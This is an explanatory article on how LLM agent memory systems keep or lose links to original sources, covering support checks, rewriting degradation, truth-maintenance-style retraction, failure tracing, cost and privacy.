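Half the claims in each set were wrong before the check. The check lowered that share in both sets, but it rejected 42 percent of the correct claims from LoCoMo and accepted more than half of the wrong claims from the other set. Zhang and Li attribute the rejections to facts that the conversations only implied or spread across many turns. The same model did far better on short invented texts, where 1.2 percent of the claims it stored were wrong. Llama 3.3 70B judged the LoCoMo conversations better. It kept 68 percent of the correct claims, and 19 percent of the claims it stored were wrong.

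In the conversation tests, the software compared each new claim with what was already in memory. This kind of check could reject a true update, such as Alice no longer being an admin, because it conflicts with the older record. It also measures whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true, and Zhang and Li warn that people may treat claims that pass as verified facts.

### What an agent loses without the originals

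Spans, episodes and support checks all depend on keeping the original text, at least for a while. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the originals contribute to correct answers. In their system, SoMem, an agent organises what it has learned into documents by topic. A footnote after each statement gives the date of the event and identifies the original messages. The software rejects any edit that changes an original message or leaves a footnote pointing to nothing.

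The researchers then froze the finished memory and blocked access to parts of it while GPT-6 Luna answered the LoCoMo questions.

| What the model could open | Single facts | Combined facts | Times and dates | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic documents and originals | 94.5% | 83.3% | 88.2% | 89.0% |
| Originals only | 92.5% | 77.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Everything except the originals | 83.4% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 80.3% |

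Accuracy fell by 8.6 points without the originals and by 2.9 points without the topic documents. Removing the originals mainly affected answers about single facts and dates, the kind of detail a summary leaves out. It hardly affected answers to questions that combine facts, presumably because the topic documents had already brought those facts together.

The result comes from one run per condition. The agent had also written its documents knowing it could go back to the originals, so it may have left out details it would otherwise have copied. Most LoCoMo questions concern what happened rather than who said it, so the 8.6 points measure the value of the original text in general. Access to originals didn't make the model more likely to say it didn't know. On the BEAM-100K questions that have no answer in the conversation, SoMem scored 23.8, while the same model scored 32.5 when it read the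 whole conversation.

Mem0 averaged 37.1 on BEAM-100K in the MemIR study, which used GPT-4.1 mini, and 49.0 in the SoMem study, which used GPT-6 Luna. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the newer model may have raised Mem0's score by more than MemIR's 7.6-point lead over SimpleMem.

Repeated rewriting makes the loss worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 visual puzzles that required inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. It could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. The researchers then had it write general lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, updating the lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

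In a larger test, the researchers changed what the model could do to its memory when it updated it.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw puzzles and solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

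Forbidding edits helped. Hiding the old lessons also helped, which suggests that earlier mistakes influence later lessons even when the model doesn't edit the old text. But every kind of lesson did worse than the raw record. Newer models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent with no memory, rose to 80 percent, then fell to 68 percent after 400 steps.

In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web page about the project, Zhang gives an example of a puzzle-solving lesson that GPT-5 mini rewrote repeatedly. The lesson was originally to look for the object with the "max size". By the fiftieth version, it referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which no longer identifies what to measure. The lesson didn't involve a user's claim, but dropping "the user thinks" from a memory causes a similar loss, because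 those words limited the claim.

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping originals as evidence and writing lessons only when there is a reason to. They don't recommend keeping everything forever, because raw histories grow without limit and an agent can't easily apply them to new kinds of problem.

The designs differ most in the last column of this table, which decides whether a stored source can affect an answer.

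| Design | What it writes | What survives later changes | What the answering model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemIR | Exact spans, and claims that cite them | The spans and the links | Selected claims with their spans and dates |
| Zep | Exact episodes, and facts linked to them | Links from every merged or repeated fact | Facts, and episodes if the developer fetches them |
| SoMem | Original messages, and topic documents with footnotes | Unaltered originals and working links | Topic documents, and originals if the agent opens them |
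| BeliefMem | Competing conclusions with message identifiers | Earlier versions and their probabilities | Conclusions with probabilities |
| ConsistencyGate | Claims that passed a support check | Whatever the memory store keeps | Claims without any added source |

### When someone withdraws a source

Links are especially useful when a source turns out to be wrong. Artificial intelligence researchers worked on this problem long before language models. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) and Doyle's fuller 1979 paper describe programs that record a justification for each belief, meaning the other beliefs it rests on. A program can follow these records back to find the exact assumptions behind any conclusion. When someone withdraws an assumption, the program updates the beliefs that depend on it and leaves the rest alone.

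A belief can have several justifications, and it stands as long as one of them is complete. The deployment agent's memory might contain these records.

| Stored claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Staging has a backup | The user's remark, or the backup log |
| Version 4 reads the old configuration | The forum post |
| The tests pass | The test run |
| Staging is ready for the upgrade | All three claims above |

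In logical form, the last claim stands if

(remark or log) and forum post and test run

If the forum poster admits to having tried only version 3, the claim about the configuration loses its only support, and so does the claim that staging is ready. The claims about the backup and the tests are unaffected, so the agent knows it only needs to read the documentation for version 4. If the user withdraws the remark about the backup, nothing changes as long as the agent has the log. An agent with only the merged claim would have to recheck everything or continue without checking.

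Withdrawing support for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Version 4 may well read the old configuration, even though the agent has lost its reason to think so. A memory system that replaced the claim with "Version 4 does not read the old configuration" would be storing a new, unsupported claim.

Doyle's later system also lets a justification depend on the absence of a belief. The log could support the backup claim only while no alarm about the backup disk is unresolved, so a false alarm would suspend the claim without deleting it. In Zep, by contrast, a fact stays ended even if a developer deletes the episode that ended it.

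Zep deletes a fact only when no remaining episode supports it. That works for the penicillin allergy, which the hospital record can support alone. It would fail for the claim that staging is ready. If the forum post were deleted, the claim would survive because the remark, the log and the test run would still be listed as support, even though essential evidence would be gone. This problem may be rare in such a graph, where most facts are simple relations between two things, but summaries contain many conclusions that depend on several sources together.

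Truth maintenance also rules out circular support. If the agent repeats the user's remark and stores its own statement, that statement depends on the remark and loses its support if the remark is retracted. The statement can't also support the remark, so the repetition that inflated BeliefMem's probability would add no evidence.

The older programs had a great advantage because they recorded exactly which beliefs and rules had produced each conclusion. A language model writes a summary after reading hundreds of messages, and the software doesn't track which ones it used. If the software links each sentence to everything in the context window, withdrawing any message puts the whole summary in doubt. If it asks the model to list what each sentence is based on, the list can be incomplete or wrong. These source records are more dependable when a model writes each claim from a small piece of text,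 as in MemIR, than when it summarizes a whole day's work.

An agent may also have acted before the withdrawal. If it has already changed a staging server, finding the claims that depended on the forum post won't undo those changes, but a record linking actions to claims would show an engineer which changes to review.

### Tracing a failure to one step

People often notice a failure before they know which source or step caused it. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recorded every operation in four memory systems, including Mem0, as a graph showing the pieces of text that went into and came out of each step. With such a graph, an investigator could trace the backup claim from the user's remark to the extraction step, where "I think" was dropped, and then to the agent's decision. The aim is to find the earliest faulty step whose correction would have fixed the answer.

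The researchers identified the faulty step in each of 160 failures by hand and then tested whether GPT-5.4 could find it. The model found it in 19 percent of cases when it read the log as one long text, 38 percent when it followed the graph, and 46 percent when it searched the recorded steps by keyword. For Mem0, where mistakes often arose while the system was writing or updating memories, following the graph raised the rate from 5 to 59 percent. For another system, EverMemOS, it lowered the rate from 18 to 8 percent.

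Even imperfect tracing led to better prompts. Deng and colleagues had a model revise only the prompts involved in the faulty steps, and after three rounds Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1 to 66.7 percent. Without tracing, the same kind of revision reduced it to 44.7 percent. The traces also showed that Mem0 tended to drop fine details during extraction, and that an update sometimes changed a memory's date but not its content, which could make an old backup look recent.

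As tested, graph tracing starts by searching for the original messages that best match the question and its correct answer. This suits an investigation after something has gone wrong, but an agent about to change the staging server doesn't yet have the correct answer to search with.

### What the records cost

Disk space is the smallest expense. The research agent that He described accumulated about 335,000 tokens in a run, or 1.3 megabytes of text at four characters per token. A thousand such runs would fit on a cheap memory stick. Full traces are larger, up to tens of megabytes for one long history.

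Model calls add more overhead. MemIR needs extra calls to write its cues and claims, and SoMem's agent may search and read several times before it answers. ConsistencyGate's five queries take about a third of a second per claim. A single-query version takes less than a thirtieth of a second but worked less well on real conversations. Tracing a failure through MemTrace's graph used almost 1.9 million tokens, while the keyword search used about 300,000. A developer can avoid most of this overhead by tracing only serious failures and requiring full evidence only for claims that could lead to a harmful action.

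Privacy is a harder problem, because original messages contain more than the claims an agent needs. A user who mentions the backup might also write in the same message that a colleague is ill. An extracted fact about the server would leave out the illness, but anyone with access to the stored original could read about it. Fu and colleagues recommend access controls and limits on how long a system keeps conversations, and Deng and colleagues add informed consent and, where possible, anonymisation.

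Links can also help with privacy, since they let software find the facts that came from a message its author wants deleted. But the removal may be incomplete. When a developer deletes an episode from Zep, Zep doesn't rewrite its summaries of people and things that also appear in other episodes, so a detail from the deleted message could survive in one of those summaries.

As a compromise, a developer could keep only the sentence that supports a claim, with its speaker and date, and delete the rest of the conversation after a set time. A record such as "User, 3 March: 'I think staging was backed up last night'" takes little space and leaves out unrelated details, such as remarks about a colleague. The agent would lose the surrounding messages, however, including any later qualification such as "Don't quote me on that", unless the software saved that too.

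### Links that mislead or go unread

A memory's link to its source can be wrong. MemIR requires every claim to cite a span, but that doesn't ensure that the span supports the claim. A model could write "The database team confirmed the backup" and cite the user's remark. SoMem's software checks that a footnote leads to a real message, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee that the statement is correct. A claim with a wrong citation may be more dangerous than one with no citation, since a reader who sees a citation may not open it. Checking whether the cited text supports the claim could catch some of these errors, though ConsistencyGate's results on real conversations suggest that it would miss many. Benchmark scores don't show how often links are wrong, because a model can give the right answer from a claim with a bad citation.

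An agent can also leave a correct link unopened. SoMem's agent decides whether to open an original, and a confident sentence gives it little reason to. An identifier such as "D2:1" shows that a source exists but doesn't reveal that it was a guess. MemIR avoids this by sending the supporting words along with the claim. In the experiments on stored memories, a label showing each claim's authority worked far better than a general warning, which suggests also stating how much authority the source has. For the backup, the label could be "User's recollection, not checked against the log". The model still has to act on the label, and some models that correctly identified the more reliable source didn't let that affect their choice.

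Finally, the source may be known, correctly linked and wrong. MemIR's span proves that the user made the remark, but not that the backup exists. Tags such as "verified" have a similar limit in Zep, which applies an episode's tag to every fact that comes from it. A verified hospital record could contain an allergy that a nurse copied from the patient's own account. The record and the intake chat would then look like two sources, although both go back to the patient. Even the backup log may show only that the backup program finished. To find out whether the backup works, an engineer would have to restore it to a spare server.
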